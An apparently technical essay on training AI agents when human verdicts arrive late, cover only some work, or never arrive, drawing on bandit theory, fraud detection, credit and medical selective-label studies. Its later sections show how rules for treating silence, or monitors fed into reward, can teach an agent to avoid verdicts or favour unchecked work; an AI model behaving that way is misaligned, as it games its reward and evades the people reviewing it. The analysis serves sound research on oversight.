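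Developers can also use old verdicts to train a reward model instead of the agent. An old verdict still applies to the work the engineer read, even if it is a poor guide to what the current agent should do. The reward model can then score the agent's latest work, but, as in RLHF, it will need new verdicts once that work differs too much from the work it was trained on.

### What theory says about late rewards

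The mathematics of delay is clearest for *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. *Regret* is the total reward the learner would have earned by always picking the best option, minus what it earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delay on regret depends on whether the problem is *stochastic*, meaning that each option's rewards follow a fixed probability distribution, or *adversarial*, meaning that the rewards can change in any way over time.

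Their results depend on G, the largest number of rewards that the learner is waiting for at once. In stochastic problems, delay adds regret of order G. The learner makes some poor choices while it waits, but the added regret does not keep growing with the number of decisions. This agrees with Liotet's finding that late rewards mostly slow learning down.

For adversarial problems, they run several copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes a choice and then waits for its reward, while other copies handle the choices in between. If 99 rewards are outstanding at any time, this takes 100 copies, and each learns from a hundredth of the decisions. With R(n) as the regret after n decisions without delay, the bound becomes

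(G + 1) × R(n / (G + 1))

With ten options, 10,000 decisions and R(n) = √(10n), which is typical apart from constants, the regret without delay is about 316. With 99 outstanding rewards, the bound is 100 × √1,000, or about 3,160. Later work improved this bound, and the best one that *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites for adversarial problems is of order √(Kn) + √D, where K is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays. In the example, that comes to about 1,300. Delay now adds a term to the bound instead of multiplying it, but unlike in the stochastic case, that term keeps growing with the number of decisions.

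If an agent's tasks and reviewers stay much the same, it is closer to the stochastic case, and a company can wait for verdicts without much harm. If they keep changing, delay keeps hurting the agent's performance. In both cases, the bounds are useful only if the rewards eventually arrive, because G grows without limit if, say, a tenth of them never do.

The delays must also be independent of the rewards. In the coding example they aren't, because flaws take time to surface. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (2024) notes that the average of the rewards that have arrived is biased when the delay depends on the reward. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) gives an extreme example. An option gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the zeros arrive immediately and the ones never arrive. Its true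 average reward is 0.5, but the average of the rewards received is 0.

Han's algorithm counts each missing reward as 1 until it arrives. The company made the mistake of counting silence as a pass, but the algorithm corrects the entry when a 0 arrives, and it keeps choosing an option only while that option still looks good after such corrections. It works even if the best option's rewards never arrive, provided that, after some waiting time, the share of each worse option's rewards still missing is smaller than the difference between that option's average reward and the best option's.

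When the share of missing verdicts is as large as the difference between two options' averages, no algorithm can be sure of choosing the better one. Han constructs two cases, each with two options whose averages differ by 1/8. Results for the worse option arrive immediately more than 7/8 of the time, yet any algorithm loses at least 1/32 per decision on average in one of the two cases. A company might face this problem if two versions of its agent differ by 3 percentage points in flaw rate and 5% of verdicts are missing for reasons related to the result. More data of the same kind may never show which version is better.

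Sometimes the delay is itself the payoff, as when a repair is judged by how long it lasts before it fails. A repair that has held for eight weeks has a payoff of at least eight weeks, so the learner gains information while it waits. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reduces the added regret from D, which here is the longest possible delay, to the second-largest average delay among the options. The advantage can disappear when the options share features, so that the result of one is evidence about the others. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves that, when longer delays mean greater losses in such problems, added regret of order D can be unavoidable even if the best option's result arrives immediately. An agent's actions also share features, so this less favourable result may be the more relevant one.

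### Estimating the verdicts that have not arrived

The simplest remedy is to train only on work older than some fixed age, as the fraud teams do. In the example with obvious and subtle flaws, a 12-week wait still misses half of the subtle ones. To find 98% of them, the company would have to wait about 68 weeks, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent. A fixed waiting period therefore works best when no verdicts can arrive after a set deadline, as with chargebacks.

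Instead of waiting, the company can estimate how many flaws are still to come. In 2014, Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to do this for online advertising, where a customer may buy something days or weeks after clicking on an advertisement. His approach fits two models together, one for whether a purchase will happen and one for how long it will take. For the coding agent, let p(x) be the probability that task x has a flaw and λ(x) the rate at which such flaws surface. Then

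P(flaw surfaces at age t) = p(x) · λ(x) · exp(−λ(x)t)  (a density over t)

P(still silent at age t) = 1 − p(x) + p(x) · exp(−λ(x)t)

A silent task may be good, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found. The second formula covers both possibilities, so the model does not have to treat silence as a pass. If 20% of 1,000 tasks are flawed and the half-life is four weeks, 900 tasks are silent at week four and 100 of those are flawed. A silent task then has an 11% chance of being flawed, which falls to 6% by week eight.

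The method cannot separate p from λ using only data from recent work. A measured rate of 10% at week four fits a true rate of 20% with a half-life of four weeks, but it also fits a true rate of 40% with a half-life of nearly ten weeks. By week eight the measured rates would differ, at 15% and 17.5%, so the company needs some older work to fit the model. It also has to assume that flaws in new work surface as quickly as flaws in old work did. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) mentions a bandit model based on Chapelle's framework that avoids the difficulty by assuming the learner already knows how long delays last.

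Survival weighting is inverse-probability weighting with maturity, m, as the probability. Each flaw that has surfaced counts as 1/m flaws. At week four, an obvious flaw counts as 2 and a subtle one as about 4.8, so the 50 obvious and 21 subtle flaws that have surfaced represent 100 of each. The reward is 1 for every task with no known flaw and 1 − 1/m for every task with a known flaw. If every flaw instead has a four-week half-life, then at week four there are 900 rewards of 1 and 100 of −1, which give the correct average of 0.8.

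Weighting adds noise. In one-week-old work, m is about 0.06 for subtle flaws, so each one found counts as 18. If m is zero, as for a fault that can only appear when the annual accounts close, weighting cannot help. A company that used the four-week half-life for every flaw would estimate a flaw rate of 14% from the mixed data rather than 20%.

### Provisional rewards

A company can also train immediately on a predicted reward. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) tested this on hotel pricing, where guests may change or cancel a booking 1 to 14 days after making it. In a simulator based on 61,619 real bookings, the study compared a learner that waited for these results with one that predicted them using a model of customers' choices.

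Predictions made no detectable difference to revenue when conditions stayed the same. When demand or competition changed in ways that the choice model could represent, the learner with predictions earned significantly more in five of ten scenarios, by up to 12.4%. When customers' behavior violated the model's assumptions, it earned 1.4% to 2.6% less. The speed of predictions therefore helped only when conditions changed and the model's assumptions still held.

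The coding agent's trainers could correct a predicted reward once the verdict arrives. A silent task might earn a provisional reward of 0.89 at week four. If someone finds a flaw at week ten, a second update applies the difference of −0.89 to the same actions. Because this update uses old data, it needs an importance ratio, and the agent may have changed too much for the correction to undo the first update exactly. If the predictions are right on average, the corrections mostly cancel out, and old data contributes little to the training signal. But if the predictions consistently miss one kind of flaw, training will have reinforced that flaw for six weeks before the corrections begin.

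### Monitoring in the blind period

The company also needs a way to notice that the agent is getting worse before verdicts arrive. Fraud teams call the wait for labels the *blind period*. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied payment data whose fraud labels arrive one to six months late. They trained a second model to predict when the fraud model would make mistakes, particularly on payments from a later period than its training data. On two datasets from a payment network, the second model identified failing fraud models before the labels arrived and worked better than statistical tests for changes in the data.

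The company could train a second model, a monitor, on the coding agent's old, fully judged work to predict which new work is likely to be flawed, using signs such as the size of the change, the files involved and the test results. If the predicted flaw rate rises after an update, the company can pause further updates until some verdicts arrive. But if new work has the same visible features as old work and fails more often, no monitor can detect the change without verdicts. An update that replaces obvious flaws with subtle ones could have this effect. The monitor works best if the company keeps its predictions out of the reward. Otherwise, training will favour work that the monitor rates highly, and the monitor will no longer be an independent check.

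### Shorter loops

Cursor's developers avoid most of these problems by collecting feedback quickly. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the Composer model. The developers turn users' responses into rewards, update the weights, test for regressions and release the new version if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the version in training is the same or almost the same as the one that produced the data. The developers say older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

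A five-hour loop can train the agent only on what people notice within five hours. If the half-life is four weeks, about one of the 200 flaws would surface in that time. Users' immediate reactions are good evidence of whether the agent did what they asked, but much weaker evidence of whether the code will still work next month. A company could use the fast loop to train the agent to do what users ask, and slower verdicts to train it to write code that keeps working. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues similarly kept investigators' feedback separate from delayed labels.

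In forecasting, developers can also shorten the delay by using questions that have already resolved. They give the agent only information from before the resolution and score its forecasts immediately, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The agent must not have learned the answer in earlier training, and its search tools must not return articles written after the resolution. Developers should also choose questions by their deadline rather than by whether they have resolved, to avoid the bias towards bills that passed early.

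The method works because the agent's forecast does not affect whether the bill passes, so one result can score any number of new forecasts by any later version of the agent, without old forecasts or importance ratios. A verdict on a code change, by contrast, applies only to that change. But when a bug surfaces after eight weeks, an engineer can often write a test that reproduces it. The current agent can then attempt the original task again, and the test will show within minutes whether its new code has the same bug.

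## Selection: verdicts on some cases and not others

Waiting brings in late verdicts, but not verdicts on work that nobody chose to review. Suppose that every review is immediate and correct, so a verdict is missing only when nobody reviewed the work. In the earlier notation, r(x) and m(x, Δ) are both 1, and the review probability is e(x).

### From bail hearings to code review

The term *selective labels* comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. A model that predicts missed court dates can therefore learn only from defendants whom judges released. Detention also hides whether the defendant would have committed another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025)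 points out that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict both outcomes.

Lending has the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record, so the company could not tell which decision was right.

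A refused loan or declined payment never has an outcome, but an engineer can still check unreviewed code. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats these cases as two versions of the problem.

### Why a verdict is missing

What the company can learn from its reviews depends on why the other verdicts are missing. Statisticians use a classification that Dhama credits to Donald Rubin:

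- *Missing by chance*: a lottery picks the tasks, so e(x) is the same for all of them. The reviewed tasks are a small copy of the whole month, and their plain average is a fair estimate.
- *Missing for recorded reasons*: e(x) varies, but only with things in the record, such as which files the agent changed. Among tasks with the same record, reviewed and unreviewed work is equally good on average. The technical name for this is "missing at random", which is easy to misread.
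- *Missing not at random*: the chance of review depends on whether the work is good, even among tasks with the same record. For example, an engineer hears a colleague complain about a feature and opens a change that looks routine on paper.

The company usually can't tell from its data whether it has recorded all the reasons why some tasks were reviewed and others weren't. To check, it would have to compare verdicts on the reviewed tasks with verdicts on the unreviewed ones, which it doesn't have.

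### A month of reviews

Suppose the reasons for reviewing some tasks and not others are all on record. Of the month's 10,000 tasks, 9,000 look routine and 1,000 look risky, and the engineers concentrate on the risky ones.

| | Routine | Risky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flawed tasks | 900 (10%) | 500 (50%) | 1,400 (14%) |
| Review probability | 2% | 80% | 9.8% on average |
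| Reviewed tasks | 180 | 800 | 980 |
| Flaws found | 18 | 400 | 418 |
| Weight per verdict | 50 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted flaws | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |

The engineers find 418 flaws in 980 reviews. They have used their time well, because 980 reviews of randomly chosen tasks would have found only about 137. But the 43% flaw rate in their reviews greatly overstates the agent's true rate of 14%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this, here using e(x) as the probability instead of maturity. One in 50 routine tasks gets a review, so each reviewed routine task counts as 50, while each reviewed risky task counts as 1.25. The weighted total is 18 × 50 + 400 × 1.25 = 1,400 flaws, which is correct.

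To see why this works in general, let F be 1 for a flawed task and 0 for a sound one, and let A be 1 if someone reviews it. The estimated number of flaws is

sum over all tasks of A × F / e(x)

For any one task, A is 1 with probability e(x) and 0 otherwise, so the average of A × F / e(x) is e(x) × F / e(x) = F. Each task therefore contributes F on average, even though most contribute nothing in a given month. This holds only if e(x) is correct, e(x) is above zero for every task (*coverage*), and the reasons for review are on record.

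*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows that selective ratings can make the worse of two models look better. People rarely rate films they dislike, so a recommender system sees few one-star ratings. In one test, the researchers started from a full table of film ratings, revealed about 5% of them in this lopsided way, and compared two sets of predictions. The first set wrongly gave five stars to many one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. The second wrongly gave five stars to many four-star films, and its true error was only 0.026. On the revealed ratings, however, the first set's error appeared to be 0.011 and the second's 0.173. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered both true errors almost exactly. A company that compares reward models only on reviewed work could likewise choose the worse one.

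Schnabel and colleagues knew the probabilities in that test because they had set them. A company also knows them if it draws reviews by lottery, even one that favours risky tasks. If engineers choose which tasks to review, the company has to estimate e(x) from their past choices. If it thinks they read 4% of routine tasks when they read 2%, it will count each routine flaw 25 times instead of 50, and its estimate will fall to 950.

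### The cost of small probabilities

A flawed task contributes 1/e(x) to the estimate if someone reviews it and 0 if not, so its contribution has a variance of (1 − e(x)) / e(x). This variance is 0.25 for a risky task and 49 for a routine one. If each task is selected for review independently, the estimate of 1,400 has a standard deviation of about 210, nearly all of it from the 18 routine flaws. Spreading the same number of reviews evenly over all tasks would reduce it to about 114. Schnabel and colleagues also show that uneven probabilities can make the error much larger for the same number of labels.

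If engineers read only 0.2% of routine tasks, they would review about 18, and each flaw they found would count as 500. There is a 15% chance that none of the 18 would be flawed, in which case the company would estimate a flaw rate of 5%. The estimates would still be right on average over many months, but a single month's estimate would be of little use.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of tasks can reduce the noise. Suppose that by luck engineers review 200 routine tasks and find 20 flaws, with the usual results for risky tasks. Ordinary weighting gives 1,500 flaws in 10,000 tasks, or 15%. The weights add up to 11,000, so dividing by their sum gives 13.6%, which is closer to the truth. This method has a small bias but usually less variance.

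A company can also cap the weights. With a cap of 10, each routine flaw counts as 10 instead of 50, and the estimated flaw rate drops to 6.8%. Tax and colleagues list the trade-off between bias and variance as an open problem in fraud detection, because removing bias nearly always adds variance, which can make the final model worse. When the probabilities are noisy estimates, as for card issuers with few transactions, Dhama pulls them towards the average of all issuers so that a few unreliable estimates don't produce enormous weights.

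### Adding a prediction

A reward model can supply a guess for every task, and the verdicts can then correct the guesses. This is the *doubly robust* estimator. If p(x) is the predicted probability of a flaw, each task contributes

p(x) + (A / e(x)) × (F − p(x))

An unreviewed task contributes only its prediction. A reviewed task also contributes the weighted error of that prediction.

Suppose the reward model predicts flaws in 8% of routine tasks and 50% of risky ones, for a total of 720 + 500 = 1,220 flaws. Among the 180 reviewed routine tasks, it predicted 14.4 flaws, but the engineers found 18. Multiplying the difference of 3.6 by 50 adds 180 flaws, which raises the total to 1,400.

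*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains that the estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If e(x) is right, A / e(x) averages 1, so the predictions cancel out and only F remains. The prediction errors average zero among reviewed tasks if p(x) is right, so wrong weights add no bias. In the example, a company that wrongly assumed 4% routine review would still arrive at 1,400 if its reward model correctly predicted 10%. If the model predicted 8% instead, the company would get 1,310. That is closer to 1,400 than it would get with weighting alone (950) or predictions alone (1,220), but such an improvement isn't guaranteed when both are wrong.

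Good predictions also reduce noise, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes this point and warns that the predictions must be independent of the verdicts that correct them. A reward model trained on the same 18 flaws might fit them so closely that little error would be left to weight.

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that the estimate stays unbiased if each prediction uses only earlier verdicts, even if the review probabilities also depend on past results. The company could therefore retrain its reward model every week and use it to set the next week's review probabilities. Dhama extends the doubly robust approach to labels that must pass several stages before they reach the training data.

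### Weights in the agent's training

The same weights can go into a policy-gradient update:

change in weights of the network ∝ (A / e(x)) × (V − b) × ∇ log π(actions | task)

Here x includes the agent's finished work, so the probability of review, e(x), can depend on how the agent did the task. Suppose the agent uses two methods equally often. One looks routine and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other looks risky and succeeds 50% of the time. Engineers review 2% of the routine-looking attempts and 80% of the risky-looking ones. If training ignores unreviewed attempts and subtracts no baseline, the routine method receives an average push of 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and the risky method receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Training then favours the worse method because engineers review it more often. Dividing by e(x) restores the correct values of 0.9 and 0.5.

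Subtracting a baseline helps, but it changes the average update when only some attempts have a reward. The average reward of the reviewed attempts is about 0.51. Subtracting it gives an update in the right direction but far too small, because nearly all the verdicts are about the risky way, whose success rate is close to that average. With the weights, any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, as it does when every attempt has a reward.

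If the verdicts are also old, each one's weight is the importance ratio ρ times 1/e(x). PPO's clipping limits only ρ, so a verdict on a routine task can still count 40 times as much as one on a risky task, and a single unusual review could noticeably change the agent.

The doubly robust version gives every attempt a reward. If the reward model predicts a 90% chance of success for a routine task, an unreviewed attempt earns 0.9. A reviewed success earns 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 5.9, and a reviewed failure earns 0.9 − 50 × 0.9 = −44.1. These rewards average 0.9, as they should, but they vary widely, so a company would probably want to cap the weights or train with large batches.

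### When routine work gets no review

Suppose the engineers stop reading routine tasks. They still find 400 flaws in the 800 risky tasks they read, and weighting still gives the correct total of 500 for the risky group. For routine tasks, e(x) is zero, so there are no verdicts to weight. The month's data would be the same whether none or all of the 9,000 routine tasks were flawed. The overall flaw rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and no statistical method can narrow that range using these data alone. The doubly robust estimator still produces an overall rate, but its estimate for routine tasks comes entirely from the reward model's predictions.

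D'Amour describes bounds of this kind for lending. One can judge a model that would approve loans the loan officers refused by calculating its performance twice, first as if all those borrowers would repay and then as if all would default. The bounds are useful when the model would approve few loans that the officers refused.

Narrowing the range requires an outside assumption. If routine tasks fail no more often than risky ones, the range becomes 5% to 50%. If last year's rate of 10% for routine tasks still holds, the answer is 14%. The company could also assume that its experts' judgment is sound. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) suggests adding artificial labels for cases on which experts nearly always make the same decision. For instance, if engineers never review documentation changes, the company could label those changes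 as sound. That may be sensible when the engineers know the agent well, but their confidence comes from its past behaviour, which training is meant to change.

Lenders have tried for decades to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called *reject inference*. One method trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label the rejected ones, and trains a new model on both groups. Another gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. Hand and Henley argued in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) that such methods need extra assumptions or information, for example from accepting some applicants the lender would normally refuse.

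Banasik, Crook and Thomas could test the size of the problem in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models* (2003) because they had data on applicants whom a lender would normally have rejected. A model trained only on applicants who would have been accepted was almost as accurate as one trained on everyone, which is encouraging for companies that review a broad range of work. But models trained only on the safest applicants did worse on the full population, and testing them on similarly safe applicants could greatly overstate their accuracy. A company that reviews only one kind of work is closer to this second case.

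### Mistakes that never come to light

Coverage is hardest to maintain when the model's own decisions determine which cases get a label, as in the alert-feedback loop. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a simple example of how severe this problem can be. A lender has two types of applicant, coded x = −1 (90% of applicants) and x = 1 (10%), and all of them would repay. The model estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx), with θ between 0 and a limit B, and the lender accepts applicants for whom θx is at least 0.

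With repayment records for everyone, retraining would set θ to 0, the best value for this very limited model. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender refuses everyone with x = −1. It then has records only for applicants with x = 1, who all repay, and a higher θ always fits those records better. Retraining therefore raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected ones 0.7%. Further retraining changes nothing, because the lender never gets repayment records for the applicants it rejects.

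Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data. For each one, the lender states a range for the probability of repayment and trains against roughly the worst case within it. They prove that each update then stays within a certain distance of the update that complete labels would give. That distance shrinks as the lender rejects fewer people or can justify narrower ranges. In simulated lending, the method's results came close to those from complete labels.

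The same loop can arise inside an AI system. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a design in which one component predicts the value of possible actions and allows only those above a threshold. Choosing more randomly among the allowed actions doesn't correct the component's mistakes about the blocked ones, because those are still never tried. To correct those mistakes, the system must give every action some minimum probability of being tried.

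A lender's model tends to keep wrongly rejecting good borrowers, while its wrong approvals are soon exposed by defaults. A reward model that sends only low-scoring code changes to engineers tends to have the opposite problem. Engineers find the sound changes it scored too low, but they don't review the flawed changes it scored too high. In agent training, overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones because they reward the agent for flawed work.

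### When reviewers know more than the records

Weighting can also fail when every group gets some review. Suppose engineers still read 180 of the 9,000 routine tasks, but often pick them on hunches they don't record. They read 10% of the flawed tasks and about 1.1% of the sound ones, so 90 of the 180 are flawed. The recorded review rate is still 2%. Weighting by it gives 90 × 50 + 400 × 1.25 = 5,000 flaws, or 50%, which is no better than the unweighted figure. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to predict that routine tasks fail as often as risky ones.

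With better hunches, it would conclude that they fail more often. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of such a reversal in medicine. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Only patients who had undergone an invasive test had labels. The models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among these patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, below the 0.5 that guessing would give.

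Schubert and colleagues attribute this to information available to doctors but not to the models. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the test only because of worrying symptoms or blood results. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease that ECGs don't show, and the model learns to treat it as one. Among untested patients, that association disappears or reverses. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to judge untested patients by a different outcome, serious heart events within 30 days. But models trained on types of heart attack that show up on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71 on untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show up, reached 0.31.

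*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can generally only bound how well an algorithm would perform if the reasons for review are unrecorded. An exact answer requires both coverage and recorded reasons, or some other source of information.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses a *shadow variable*, which is related to the missing reward but does not affect whether the reward is missing. In the paper's medical example, patients whose symptoms get worse may skip a health questionnaire, but the hospital still records their later laboratory results, which contain information about the missing answers.

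For the coding company, the shadow variable could be an automatic crash log that covers every task. Suppose that among the 180 reviewed routine tasks, 40% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones later crashed. Across all 9,000 routine tasks, 13% crashed. If p is the true share of flawed tasks, then

0.13 = 0.40 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p)

and p is 10%, the correct answer. The company doesn't need to know anything about the engineers' hunches. But the method fails if engineers open some tasks because they have seen the crash log, since crashes would then be too common among reviewed tasks. It also fails if flawed and sound tasks crash equally often, and it becomes very noisy if the difference is small.

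Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between decision-makers. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges. A model picks the riskiest of these for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return to court with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. This works if judges receive similar cases. A company could adapt the method if it assigned tasks to engineers at random and some of them reviewed far more than others, though it would learn nothing about tasks that even the most thorough engineer skips.

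### Thumbs up, thumbs down

In consumer products, users decide whether to give a verdict, and how often they do so depends partly on the type of request. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy part of a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

Wang and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback on three datasets with known ratings. On one of them, a reward model trained on copying alone explained 12% of the variation in the true ratings. Inverse-probability weighting explained only 6% and a standard doubly robust method 10%, partly because both still treated every answer that nobody copied as bad. Their own method, which estimates separately whether users liked an answer and whether they tend to react to answers of that kind, explained 31%. It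 also produced safer chatbots in later training. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that those estimates are correct, which is hard to check outside a simulation.

Ratings are also missing not at random if unhappy users are more likely than happy users to leave them. For example, 1,000 conversations on one topic might receive 30 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. If happy and unhappy users are equally likely to respond, a third of the conversations went well. But the same counts would result if 60% went well, with 5% of happy users and 15% of unhappy users responding, or if 75% went well, with response rates of 4% and 24%. Two counts aren't enough to determine both response rates and the share of conversations that went well, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't change that.

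In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether rough knowledge of response rates can correct selection bias. They took 20,000 answers from a public dataset and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had rated it at least 7 out of 10, which 62.5% were. They then sorted the requests into 18 topics and dropped the answers that did not fit any topic, about half of the total.

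The simulated users gave honest ratings but did not always respond. For each topic, the researchers drew a response rate for happy users between 2% and 12%, and a multiplier on that rate for unhappy users between 1 and some maximum. They compared the plain average of the ratings, inverse-probability weighting by topic, and a statistical model. The model's prior assumptions, both with wide margins, were that about 7% of happy users respond and that unhappy users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond.

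| Maximum multiplier for unhappy users | Error of plain average | Error of weighting by topic | Error of model with prior assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract puts the plain average's error at 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results the error is 2.5 points when happy and unhappy users respond equally often. In that case the correction made the estimate worse, because its model assumed a bias that wasn't there. When the response rates differed, the correction was much more accurate than the alternatives, with an error of about 4 to 13 points. Weighting by topic could not remove the bias, because it works only if happy and unhappy users within a topic are equally likely to respond.

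The prior assumptions were essential, because similar models without them missed by 22 to 33 points when the maximum multiplier was 10. The assumptions also suited the simulation well, since 7% is exactly the middle of the range from which the researchers drew happy users' response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies can set the assumptions from their own counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, but to convert those counts into response rates, a company has to guess the average quality. Morandi and Viswanathan use 50% and argue that the wide margins allow for a poor guess.

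Even with good assumptions, the estimate is still very uncertain. At a maximum multiplier of 10, the model estimated that 55% of answers were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. That interval is too wide to show whether a new chatbot version is a few points better than the last. If reviewers instead judged 400 randomly chosen answers, the interval would be less than 10 points wide, and the company would not need to assume anything about who leaves ratings.

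## Silence: what to assume when no verdict comes

If an engineer never responds to a code change, the change may be good, bad or unread. Giving more weight to verdicts on changes that were unlikely to be reviewed can make up for the missing ones, but only if the company knows each change's probability of review and none of them is zero. Otherwise, the company has to make some assumption about unjudged work, even if it leaves that work out of training.

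*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) represents missing rewards with a symbol distinct from zero. In its example, an agent stops receiving rewards when its human supervisor leaves. The task is unchanged, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. A policy-gradient update cannot use this symbol, because it multiplies each episode's gradient by a number. In practice, developers drop an episode that has no verdict, count it as a pass or count it as a failure.

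### Three rules and what they reward

Suppose an attempt is accepted with probability p, and earns 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected. If every attempt gets a verdict, the average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The agent can also avoid a verdict, for instance by stopping before it has changed any code.

If the company drops unjudged episodes, avoidance adds nothing to the update, just as if its reward were 0. On a task with p = 0.3, the average reward for an attempt is −0.4, so training makes attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of the agent's options add up to one, avoidance becomes more likely even though no update rewarded it. This happens whenever p is below one half.

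If silence counts as a pass, an agent earns the full reward of 1 by avoiding a verdict, and attempting the task can match that only if success is certain. Fraud teams can treat undisputed payments as genuine because ordinary shoppers don't adapt to that rule, but an agent in training adapts to the rule that sets its reward.

If silence counts as a failure, avoidance earns −1, so attempting has a higher expected reward whenever success is possible. But good work that nobody answers also earns −1. The rule makes most sense when people respond quickly to anything they like. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's training for code completion, records a rejection if the programmer doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds. That limit is reasonable for a suggestion on the programmer's screen, but not for a code change waiting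 in a queue.

More generally, let a be the probability that an attempt gets a verdict.

| Rule for silence | Average reward of an attempt | Reward of avoidance | When avoidance pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the episode | a(2p − 1) | 0 (no update) | p below ½ |
| Count it as a pass | 1 − 2a(1 − p) | 1 | Whenever an attempt could be rejected |
| Count it as a failure | 2ap − 1 | −1 | Never |

If silence counts as a pass, the reward for imperfect work rises as a, the chance of a verdict, falls, so training favours work that people don't check. Counting silence as a failure makes the reward rise with a, so training favours work that gets a response. Under this second rule, a method that succeeds 90% of the time but gets a verdict only 2% of the time has an average reward of −0.96, while one that succeeds 50% of the time and gets a verdict 80% of the time averages −0.2. If a is the same for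 everything the agent does, the rule still ranks methods correctly, but the differences between them shrink.

### How a baseline moves the threshold

With a baseline b, the average push towards attempting is proportional to 2p − 1 − b, while a dropped episode still contributes nothing. Avoidance therefore wins when

p < (1 + b) / 2

Dropping an episode amounts to giving it a reward of b. If b is the average reward of judged attempts, an attempt that gets no verdict is treated as average, and the agent learns to avoid every task that is harder than average.

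This effect can reinforce itself. Suppose four kinds of task are equally common, with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The average is 60%, so training discourages attempts at the two hardest kinds. Once the agent avoids those, the average among judged attempts rises to 80%. The 70% tasks are now below average, so training discourages those too. Eventually the agent attempts only the easiest kind, unless it gets better at the others fast enough.

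A separate baseline for each task removes this threshold. If b is the mean reward of the judged attempts at the same task, their advantages add up to zero, however hard the task is. Training still favours successful attempts over failed ones, but it does not push the agent to attempt or avoid the task. It also does not reverse avoidance the agent has already learned.

The result changes again if unjudged episodes count towards the task's average but contribute no gradient. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) treats unfinished research episodes this way. Let u be the share of episodes without a verdict. If these episodes enter the average as 0, the mean advantage of an attempt is u(2p − 1), and the threshold is one half again. If they enter as −1, the mean advantage is 2up, which always favours attempting.

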